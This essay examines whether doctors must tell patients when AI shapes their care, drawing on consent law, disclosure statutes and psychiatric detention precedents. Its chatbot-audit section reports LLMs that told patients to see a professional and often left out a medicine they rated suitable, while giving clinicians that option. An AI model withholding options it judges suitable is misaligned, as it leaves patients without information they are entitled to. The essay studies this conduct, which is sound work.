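On Cohen's view, a doctor should disclose reliance on AI when there is no good evidence that it works. An opaque system might seem like a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and any reasonable patient would want to know that a doctor had consulted one. Cohen replies that the toy's real fault is the lack of any reason to think it works, rather than its opacity. Doctors could rely on aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked because they had good evidence that it did.

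Comparing the software to a substitute doctor is more promising for patients. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man agreed to surgery by one urologist, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's highest court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. The comparison is stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the software's recommendation, but most substitute-doctor cases concern who operated, not who gave the advice.

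Using AI might also resemble a conflict of interest if the hospital bought the software to save money, though not if it bought the software to improve care. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it, and the court held that he should have disclosed this interest.

Cohen thinks an informed-consent claim is more plausible when the AI is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision or serves some goal other than the patient's health, or when the patient asks about AI and the doctor lies. As for what the law should be, he thinks the case for disclosure is strongest when the doctor isn't free to depart from the system's advice or lacks good grounds for believing it.

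Owen's case is mixed by these standards. The model is opaque, and its result is the main reason to depart from the guideline. But a randomised comparison supports the model, and his oncologist is free to ignore its result.

A simpler and stronger argument for disclosure is that doctors already have to explain the main alternatives and their likely benefits. Owen's main alternative is hormone therapy, and the estimate that it would help him very little comes entirely from the model. His oncologist would mention a genetic test if one had produced that estimate, and can't explain the likely benefit honestly without mentioning the model.

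It should matter to Owen that his doctor judged hormone therapy to be of little use from one test and the trial behind it, not from examining him. He can't weigh the advice properly if he thinks it rests on long experience with men like him. How well the test works matters more than whether it uses AI. Some patients will disagree, like the man Cohen imagines who won't trust AI with his cancer because AI was involved in the accident that killed his brother. American courts applying their usual legal standard would probably disregard his objection as unreasonable, but under *Montgomery* an oncologist who knew about it might have to tell him that the test uses AI.

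### The case against a general duty

Hatherley goes further than Cohen and denies that doctors have even a moral duty to disclose their use of AI for decision support. He is asking whether it is wrong for a doctor to say nothing, not whether telling the patient would be wise or kind. He examines four arguments for such a duty and rejects all four.

One argument for disclosure appeals to risk. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes disclose three risks of opaque AI: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's situation. Hatherley thinks the danger from cyberattacks that feed the system doctored data is exaggerated, because their most likely use is insurance fraud and simple detectors catch most attempts. If a system is unreliable, he says, doctors should restrict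 its use or not use it, instead of asking patients to accept the danger. He also thinks it is a double standard to demand warnings about biased software when doctors don't warn patients about their own biases.

His reply on unreliable systems is right about the worst ones, since disclosure would not make it acceptable to choose Ruth's care with an untested model. But doctors use many good treatments that have known risks, and they disclose those risks. Cohen gives the example of a breast cancer system that works less well for African-American women because too few of them were in its training data, but might still give them better results than the alternative. In that case, telling them could be better than saying nothing or withdrawing the system. *Race in the Machine* similarly argues that the consent process should change so that people of colour learn when their care is managed by a technology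 that probably encodes past inequities.

Telling patients about a bias does not remove it. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) calls for bioethics to separate autonomy from beneficence and justice. A hospital that warned every patient about a biased model would respect their autonomy more than one that said nothing, but it would still give some of them worse care.

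Hatherley's discussion of materiality is more persuasive. Findley and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI use is probably material if a substantial number of patients would change their decision on hearing about it. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He adds that a reasonable patient would not reject a system that works better than people do.

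The comparison with sexuality is limited because a model's error rate matters a great deal to whether its advice is good, and a doctor's sexuality doesn't. It is also reasonable to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to work better than people, and much of the software in psychiatry hasn't. Justia Verdict also rejects the comparison between collaborating with an AI model and consulting a journal article. In Owen's case, the practical difference is that another doctor can read an article about men in his risk group and judge whether it applies to him, but no doctor can check the model's prediction by looking at his slides.

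The last argument is that hidden values and opaque reasoning undermine the patient's part in the decision. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who admits "the AI said so" has still explained nothing. He considers the danger negligible as long as the doctor knows which values the system contains and discusses the options responsibly. That condition is demanding, because an oncologist who sees only the result "negative" may not know where the developer set the cut-off.

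He also warns that disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and developers an excuse. A hospital might use a bad system, mention it on a form, and later claim that the patient had accepted the risk. Lawmakers could remove this danger by stating that disclosure does not waive any of the patient's rights.

Owen's oncologist should tell him about the test, because the recommendation depends on it. DataEthics.eu's *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* also focuses on serious medical decisions. These arguments don't support a duty to tell patients about every use of software. Cohen notes that too much disclosure makes it hard for patients to tell serious risks from trivial ones, and a form that mentioned "supervised and unsupervised machine learning" wouldn't help patients.

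### How disclosure affects trust

In a survey of about 2,000 American adults, published in 2024, Platt and colleagues found that a majority considered it very important to be notified when AI was involved in their care. It is easy to say yes to such a question, so the answers don't show that people would act on the information.

Attitudes also vary widely between countries. Cohen cites a 2017 report in which 69% of respondents in Nigeria, but only 27% in the UK, would let a robot perform major surgery on them if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. These answers are old, and advice from software is less alarming than surgery by a robot.

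Some evidence that people distrust doctors merely for using AI has appeared since 2024, when Hatherley wrote that there was none. In 2025 Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for doctors. When an advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI, even for paperwork, people rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment. The differences were fairly small, and choosing a stranger from an advertisement is unlike listening to an oncologist you already know.

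An experiment with psychiatric patients had the opposite result. Some of the researchers behind the Danish model of compulsory admission invited about 5,800 patients of the same region's psychiatric services to an online survey, and 992 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about clinical decisions supported by machine learning, to read about ordinary clinical decisions, or to read nothing. Patients who had read about machine learning trusted such systems slightly more than the other two groups.

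The two experiments may have had different results because the Danish patients read an explanation of how doctors would use the software, while the Americans saw little more than a label. The participants and questions also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a bare notice could be the worst form of disclosure, because it may lower trust without helping anyone judge the advice.

More trust isn't always better, though. A leaflet that made patients trust an inaccurate suicide score would harm them. The Danish experiment didn't test whether the extra trust was deserved. A better experiment would describe a reliable system to some patients and an unreliable one to others, and see whether the explanation helped them tell the two apart.

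### Laws that require notice

Few laws require doctors to tell patients about AI, and those that do differ in which uses they cover:

| Law | When patients must hear about AI | Does it cover Owen's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 (in force since September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment based on the patient's record | Probably |
| Texas House Bill 149 (in force since January 2026) | A provider uses an AI system in relation to a health service or treatment | Possibly |
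| California Assembly Bill 3030 (in force since January 2025) | Generative AI writes a message about the patient's clinical information | No |
| Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (in force since August 2025) | A therapist uses AI to support therapy and records or transcribes the session | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (applies from December 2027) | A high-risk system on the Act's own list makes or assists a decision about a person | Probably not |

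House Bill 149 requires notice by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It is less clear whether the law covers software that patients never interact with. Neither Texas law requires the doctor to say how accurate the system is, so a sentence on an admission form might be enough to comply.

California's rule also requires instructions for reaching a human, but it exempts any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The rule doesn't apply to a model that scores a biopsy without generating a message to the patient. Of these places, only Illinois requires the therapist to get the patient's consent as well as give notice, and its rule concerns AI that supports therapy sessions.

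The EU AI Act's duty to inform people covers only some high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check, or if it appears on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's third annex. The duty applies only to systems on that list, which includes software for emergency healthcare triage but not medical devices in general. A hospital in France would probably not have to tell Owen about his test under this article, although French consent law might still require it. If the same hospital used a model like Ruth's to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would have to tell them.

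### What Owen's oncologist could say

In 1989 the physician Howard Brody proposed that doctors should do their usual thinking out loud, in language the patient understands, and then answer questions. Cohen doubts that this describes existing law, because doctors routinely leave out what influenced them. It is still a good model for a conversation. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, also base their proposal on shared decision-making. Owen's oncologist might say:

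> "A company's software analysed images of your biopsy and some facts about your cancer, and it predicts that hormone therapy would help you very little. In a trial, of every 200 men with your result who had radiotherapy alone, about 15 had cancer that spread to distant parts of the body within 15 years. Among men who also had four months of hormone therapy, it was about 14. Your cancer is riskier than some of theirs, so hormone therapy might help you a bit more than that. Treatment has also changed since the trial. The software didn't take into account how you feel about hot flushes or losing your sex drive, or how much you would worry if you went without hormone therapy. I can't tell you why it gave this result. Guidelines generally favour hormone therapy for men in your risk group, but I think the test is a good reason to leave it out. You can have radiotherapy alone, add hormone therapy,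 or see another specialist first. Which worries you more, the side effects or the cancer coming back?"

This takes less than two minutes. It gives Owen numbers instead of the word "negative", and separates the software's prediction from the oncologist's opinion. It doesn't explain neural networks, because that wouldn't help him choose. If the oncologist disagreed with the test, they should tell Owen and explain why. They should also ask how he feels about the side effects before mentioning the result, since the Dutch interviews with breast cancer patients suggest that a recommendation can shape what people say they value.

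Ruth may also be able to consent, as long as she is free to choose between hospital and home. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Holly Dubois calls it a fallacy to assume that a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder permanently reduces someone's ability to make decisions. Ruth may know what raised her score, which gives her psychiatrist a practical reason to mention it. The psychiatrist should add that most such scores are false alarms, and that they don't measure whether a hospital stay would help.

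### What chatbots tell patients and clinicians

Many patients will also ask a chatbot, and may get a different answer from the one their doctor would get. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 LLMs on 19 invented mental health cases. It presented each case in three ways: as a clinician's note, as a relative's description, and as the person's own account. Each version came with five questions, one asking what the model would recommend in general and the others asking about medicines, therapy, procedures or apps. Every model answered every combination three times, which produced 35,055 responses.

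The models told patients and relatives to consult a professional in 95% of responses and clinicians in 66%. They also named different treatments. For binge-eating disorder, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only medicine with US approval for that condition, at the following rates:

| Who is asking | "What would you recommend?" | "Are there any medicines?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
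| Relative | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

The models told a clinician about the drug whichever question the clinician asked, but usually told a patient about it only if the patient asked about medicines. When asked the general question, 25 of the 41 models recommended the drug to the clinician all three times and never to the patient.

These comparisons overstate the effect of who is asking, because the three versions contained slightly different facts. In the 17 cases that described a disorder, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the relative's version named it in six and the patient's in seven. But a missing diagnosis can't easily explain the whole gap for lisdexamfetamine, since most models suggested it when patients asked about medicines. In a separate test, 20 models that had never suggested the drug to patients unprompted rated its suitability at an average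 of 2.2 for these patients and 2.0 for clinicians' patients, on a scale from −3 to 3.

The audit doesn't show that the models were wrong to hold back, because Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, given how often experts disagree about them. Caution can also be sensible, since someone who describes binge eating may have bulimia, for which the drug carries significant risks. Still, patients need to know their options, and when asked a general question, the models often left out one that they themselves rated highly.

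The audit covered only mental health and tested the models without the added instructions, memory and web search that consumer chatbots have, so Owen might get a fuller answer. He would be safer asking a specific question, such as why doctors might add hormone therapy to radiotherapy for his risk group, and taking the answer to his oncologist.

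## Notice and challenge when admission is compulsory

Doctors must accept Owen's refusal of hormone therapy, but the law may let them admit Ruth to hospital even if she refuses. In England and Wales they can do so whether or not she has decision-making capacity, so asking for her consent doesn't give her a veto. Her agreement might also mean little, because a patient who accepts a voluntary bed knowing that the alternative is detention hasn't agreed freely, and a patient without capacity can't give valid consent.

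Ruth can still have notice that doctors are detaining her and why, a hearing before someone independent, and a way to contest the evidence. These protections also have to cover any software that helped produce the decision.

### What the courts require

In 1968, Frits Winterwerp stole documents from a Dutch registry office. Police found him lying naked on a bed in a cell, and the local mayor committed him to a psychiatric hospital. Courts then renewed his detention year after year on reports from the doctor treating him. He complained that no court had heard him or told him of its orders, that he had no lawyer, and that he could not challenge the reports.

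In *Case of Winterwerp v. The Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set three conditions for compulsory psychiatric detention. Except in an emergency, objective medical expertise must reliably show that the person has a true mental disorder. The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement, and the detention may last only as long as the disorder does.

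The court saw no reason to doubt the medical evidence and held that his detention met these conditions. But it found that the Netherlands had violated his right to have a court review the detention, because nobody had heard him. He had also lost control of his property without a hearing, which was a separate violation, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Winterwerp v. Netherlands*. A hearing is therefore necessary even when the evidence is good, and Ruth should be able to respond to the score even if it is very accurate.

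In *Addington v. Texas*, decided the same year, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him. He accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The standard the Court set is higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned that a person shouldn't share the risk of error equally with the state when a mistake would injure the person far more.

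The court rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because danger depends on how experts interpret the facts, and it doubted that psychiatrists could ever meet that standard. It also expected doctors, family and friends to notice and correct mistaken commitments. That seems optimistic, since a needless detention can look just like a successful one. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the court should have required the criminal standard.

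*Addington* concerned indefinite commitment, so it doesn't set the standard for the short emergency hold that Ruth would face first in the United States. In England and Wales, a detained patient can apply to a tribunal, where the hospital only has to show that the patient more likely than not meets the criteria for detention.

English law is stricter about the examination itself. NHS England's *Court's ruling on remote MHA assessments* explains that the words "personally seen" and "personally examined" in the *Mental Health Act 1983* require the doctors and the approved mental health professional to be physically present with the patient. A doctor who had only read Ruth's score could not lawfully recommend detaining her.

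The new grounds for detention in the *Mental Health Act 2025*, including the test of "serious harm", will also apply when a hospital renews a detention for treatment. A few other sections took effect in February 2026, but the rest, including these grounds, have no timetable, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*. NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) expects the whole reform to take eight to ten years. In April 2026, a health minister answering a question about the *Mental Health Act 2025* said the priority for the year was to revise the Code of Practice, the statutory guidance for staff. The revised code would be a sensible place to explain how staff may use risk scores.

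### Whether the law should allow such detention at all

Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities provides that "the existence of a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty", as quoted in ESCWA's *Article 14 Liberty and security of person*. States disagree about whether this forbids detaining people because they have a mental disorder and pose a danger, or only detaining them because of the disorder alone.

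The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, takes the first view. Its *Guidelines on article 14 of the Convention* (2015) call the ban absolute, even when a person seems dangerous to themselves or others. The committee points out that the drafters considered banning only detention based "solely" on disability, but states opposed the word because it could have allowed detention for disability combined with danger. The committee also argues that everyone has the freedom to take risks and make mistakes, and that criminal law can deal with people who harm others.

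On this view, a suicide score could not be a lawful reason to detain Ruth, however accurate it was. Models that produce these scores also tend to rely heavily on psychiatric history, as the Amsterdam models did, so a detention based on the score would be partly based on disability.

One objection is that some people want to die only while they are ill and are later glad that someone stopped them. The committee's answer is to offer voluntary support, including in a crisis, but that won't protect someone who refuses all of it. Another UN body, the Human Rights Committee, decided in 2014 that detention could be lawful as a last resort to prevent serious harm. WNUSP (2013), a global organisation of people with psychosocial disabilities, had argued against that position while the Human Rights Committee was drafting it.

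Most governments still allow such detention, and the disability committee's guidelines do not bind them as a court ruling would. The dispute continues in Europe, where governments have drafted a protocol to regulate involuntary placement and treatment. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) gave the draft a negative opinion because it might conflict with the UN convention. That opinion is not binding, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe issues negative opinion* (2026), and the Committee of Ministers will decide. In July, 13 organisations repeated their opposition to the protocol in Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026).

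### Whether a risk score can count as evidence

A score can't satisfy *Winterwerp* by itself. Suicidal thoughts are not a diagnosis, so a model that predicts self-harm doesn't show that Ruth has a mental disorder. It is harder to say whether the score can help prove that she is in danger.

The first objection is that the score describes a group, so it can't show whether Ruth will be one of the 12 in 100 people with her result who harm themselves within a year. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this problem with a rodeo watched by a thousand people, only 499 of whom paid. Any one spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems wrong to hold a spectator liable on that probability alone, because it applies equally to the 499 who paid.

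Greiner and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals should decide whether to admit a patient by working with the patient to understand their psychology, relationships and current stresses, not by applying a risk threshold.

The reply is that the rodeo concerns a past act, for which there could be a ticket stub or a witness, whereas nobody can witness what Ruth will do next month. Every forecast about her has to generalise from other people. A psychiatrist who finds her worrying is relying on patients they have met or read about, without having counted how many of them came to harm. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court described psychiatric diagnosis as impressions "filtered through the experience of the diagnostician". A psychiatrist's confidence is not much of a guide either. The psychiatrists surveyed by Lavie and colleagues split almost evenly over the hard cases, but rated their confidence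 in those decisions at 68 out of 100 on average.

The reply is right about forecasting, because a tribunal that listens to a psychiatrist's impression of danger can't consistently refuse to hear about a well-tested model on the grounds that it learned from groups. The model's score is therefore relevant evidence, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Ruth can tell a psychiatrist that the tablets in her bag are for her sister, and the psychiatrist can change their mind. The model can't use her explanation unless someone enters it, and it can't answer her lawyer's questions.

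A tribunal can also easily confuse how sure it must be with how great the danger must be. It could be 95% sure that Ruth's risk is about 12%, which would be clear and convincing evidence of a modest danger. Or it could be 55% sure that her risk is 80%, which would be weak evidence of a grave one. Testing a model can make a tribunal surer of the figure, but it can't settle how high the figure must be before the state may lock someone up.

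The psychiatrists in Addington's case testified that he was "probably dangerous", a description that a 12% risk would not normally justify. The coming English test is looser because it requires that serious harm "may be caused", which is true at a risk of 12% or even 2%. Decisions will therefore depend mostly on the judgement of the harm's "nature, degree and likelihood".

For an assessment, the English wording also requires the doctors to believe that serious harm may occur "unless the patient is so detained". A risk score like Ruth's can't meet this condition because it estimates only the patient's risk, not what detention would change.

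### A secret score in a criminal court

The nearest precedent on a score with a secret method comes from criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the program's accuracy because its developer treated the method as a trade secret, and that the judge had sentenced him on the basis of a group's characteristics.

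Wisconsin's highest court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), noting that he could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the scores, though not how the program weighed them. The court also barred judges from relying on the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required that judges receive written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

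The ruling helps Ruth more than it helps the hospital, though a hospital's lawyer could cite it to show that courts tolerate secret scores. Loomis's crimes gave the judge a reason to punish him and determined his maximum sentence. Ruth has committed no crime, so a forecast would be a large part of the case for detaining her. It is difficult to see why a score should decide whether she loses her liberty when it may not decide whether a convicted man goes to prison.

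Detention in hospital is treatment and usually much shorter than six years, as the lawyer could point out. But Loomis had a lawyer and saw the report before the judge sentenced him, while Ruth could be on a locked ward before she has spoken to a lawyer.

American courts have also allowed risk scores in civil commitment. In 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court accepted them as evidence for committing people as sexually violent. But those scores came from published checklists, so an opposing expert could check the items and recalculate the total. Ruth's lawyer couldn't do that with a proprietary model.

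### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Detention clearly has such effects. But if a psychiatrist reads the score, interviews Ruth and then decides, the decision isn't based solely on automation, so at first sight Article 22 doesn't apply.

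The EU's Court of Justice made that defence harder in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having made any decision, while the lender could claim not to know how the score worked.

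It isn't clear how strongly a psychiatrist would have to draw on a score for the same rule to apply. If doctors detained 97 of every 100 people with a high score and rarely recorded any other reason, a court might well find that the software was making the decisions. If they detained 40 and gave separate reasons for each, it probably wouldn't. The ruling concerned loans, and a court might treat a medical examination differently. If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would struggle to justify the detentions, because the article bars automated decisions based on health data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the patient.

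In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court decided what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation could, for example, show how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

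This is close to what Ruth needs. If she were told "Without the admission in 2018, your score would have been in the middle range", she could spot the error, because she was never admitted in 2018. But the ruling concerned automated decisions under Article 22, so a hospital could reply that it doesn't apply because a psychiatrist made the decision. She would still have the ordinary right to get a copy of her data, including the score, and to have mistakes in it corrected.

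Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the decision. If the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, the affected person is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, like the Act's duty to inform people, Article 86 applies only to systems on the list of sensitive uses, so it might not cover Ruth's score. It will also probably matter little before December 2027.

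None of this helps Ruth directly if she is in England, where the AI Act doesn't apply and the two EU rulings don't bind the courts. British law has replaced Article 22 with rules that depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, which leaves much the same argument about whether a psychiatrist who glances at a score meets that test.

### Scoring patients without telling them

A hospital could calculate a suicide score for every patient and show it only to staff. (Testing a model without letting clinicians see the results is different, because those scores can't affect anyone's care.) The best argument for doing this without telling patients is that those in most danger might refuse if asked. If the score leads only to a phone call or an earlier appointment, they lose little by not being asked. Patients could also be frightened to learn that they were scored as likely to attempt suicide.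 This worry is fairly weak, since a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal, although being told a score is different from being asked a question.

The case against scoring patients without telling them is stronger in psychiatry than in most screening. Patients can't correct a score they don't know about. A score that a hospital created to offer help also stays in the record, where a different doctor may see it when considering whether to detain the patient. Patients may also eventually find out that they were scored.

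In 2014, the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its users followed and emailed the user when a tweet sounded suicidal. Samaritans did not notify the people whose tweets were scanned. Critics warned that bullies could use the alerts to target people when they were vulnerable, and some people said they would stop writing openly about their mental health. The charity suspended the app within two weeks.

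There seems to be no good study of whether fear of being scored stops people from seeking psychiatric care, but there is evidence about fear of detention. Swartz, Swanson and Hannon reported in 2003 that about a third of 104 Americans with schizophrenia or related illnesses named fear of forced treatment as a barrier to seeking help. In 2020 Blanchard and Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they had feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Both studies rely on people's own explanations, and neither involved software. If patients come to believe that a score can get them detained, some would probably become more guarded, which would also leave the models with less information to learn from.

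The Danish patients trusted machine learning slightly more after reading about it, which is a reason not to assume that openness frightens people away. But they were answering a survey, not facing detention. A better test would be to randomly choose some clinics to tell patients about scoring, then compare how many patients at those clinics and at the others kept their appointments and disclosed suicidal thoughts.

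Until someone does that, a hospital should tell all its patients in general terms that it calculates such scores and how staff may use them. It needn't ask each patient for permission if a score leads only to an offer of help. Staff should tell a patient when a score influences a decision about them. Hospitals should also bar staff from using a screening score as a reason for detention, or the promise that it exists only to offer help would be false.

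### What Ruth and her lawyer need to see

Ruth could have settled some of this while she was well. The 2025 Act provides for advance choice documents, in which people can set out what they would want if they became ill. According to Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*, NHS bodies will have a duty to help patients make these documents where the bodies consider it appropriate. The Act doesn't single out AI, but Ruth could write that she wants staff to interview her before they look at her score, tell her what raised it, and let her sister check the facts. The document couldn't prevent a lawful detention, but her lawyer could cite it if staff ignored it without a reason.

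If doctors do detain her, she and her lawyer should receive:

- the hospital's record of the score, including the data behind it and how the doctors used it
- the event the model predicts and the period it covers
- the facts that raised her score most, and what the score would be without them
- the model's results for emergency patients at this hospital, including the share of high scores that were false alarms
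- the doctors' own evidence of disorder and danger from examining her
- the alternatives they considered, such as letting her go home to her sister, and why they rejected them
- the name of someone who can answer questions about the model at the hearing

The source code is not on the list because it would take an expert weeks to examine, and the other items are more likely to reveal a mistake. If the hospital can't supply those other items because its contract with the developer forbids it, the tribunal should give the score no weight. There are sometimes good reasons to withhold part of the record from a patient, for example if a relative gave information in confidence. English tribunals can keep a document from a patient when disclosure would probably cause serious harm, though they can often still show it to her lawyer.

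The hospital should hand all this over with the detention papers. If Ruth had to request her records under data protection law, the hospital would normally have a month to answer, and her detention for assessment could be over by then because it lasts at most 28 days.
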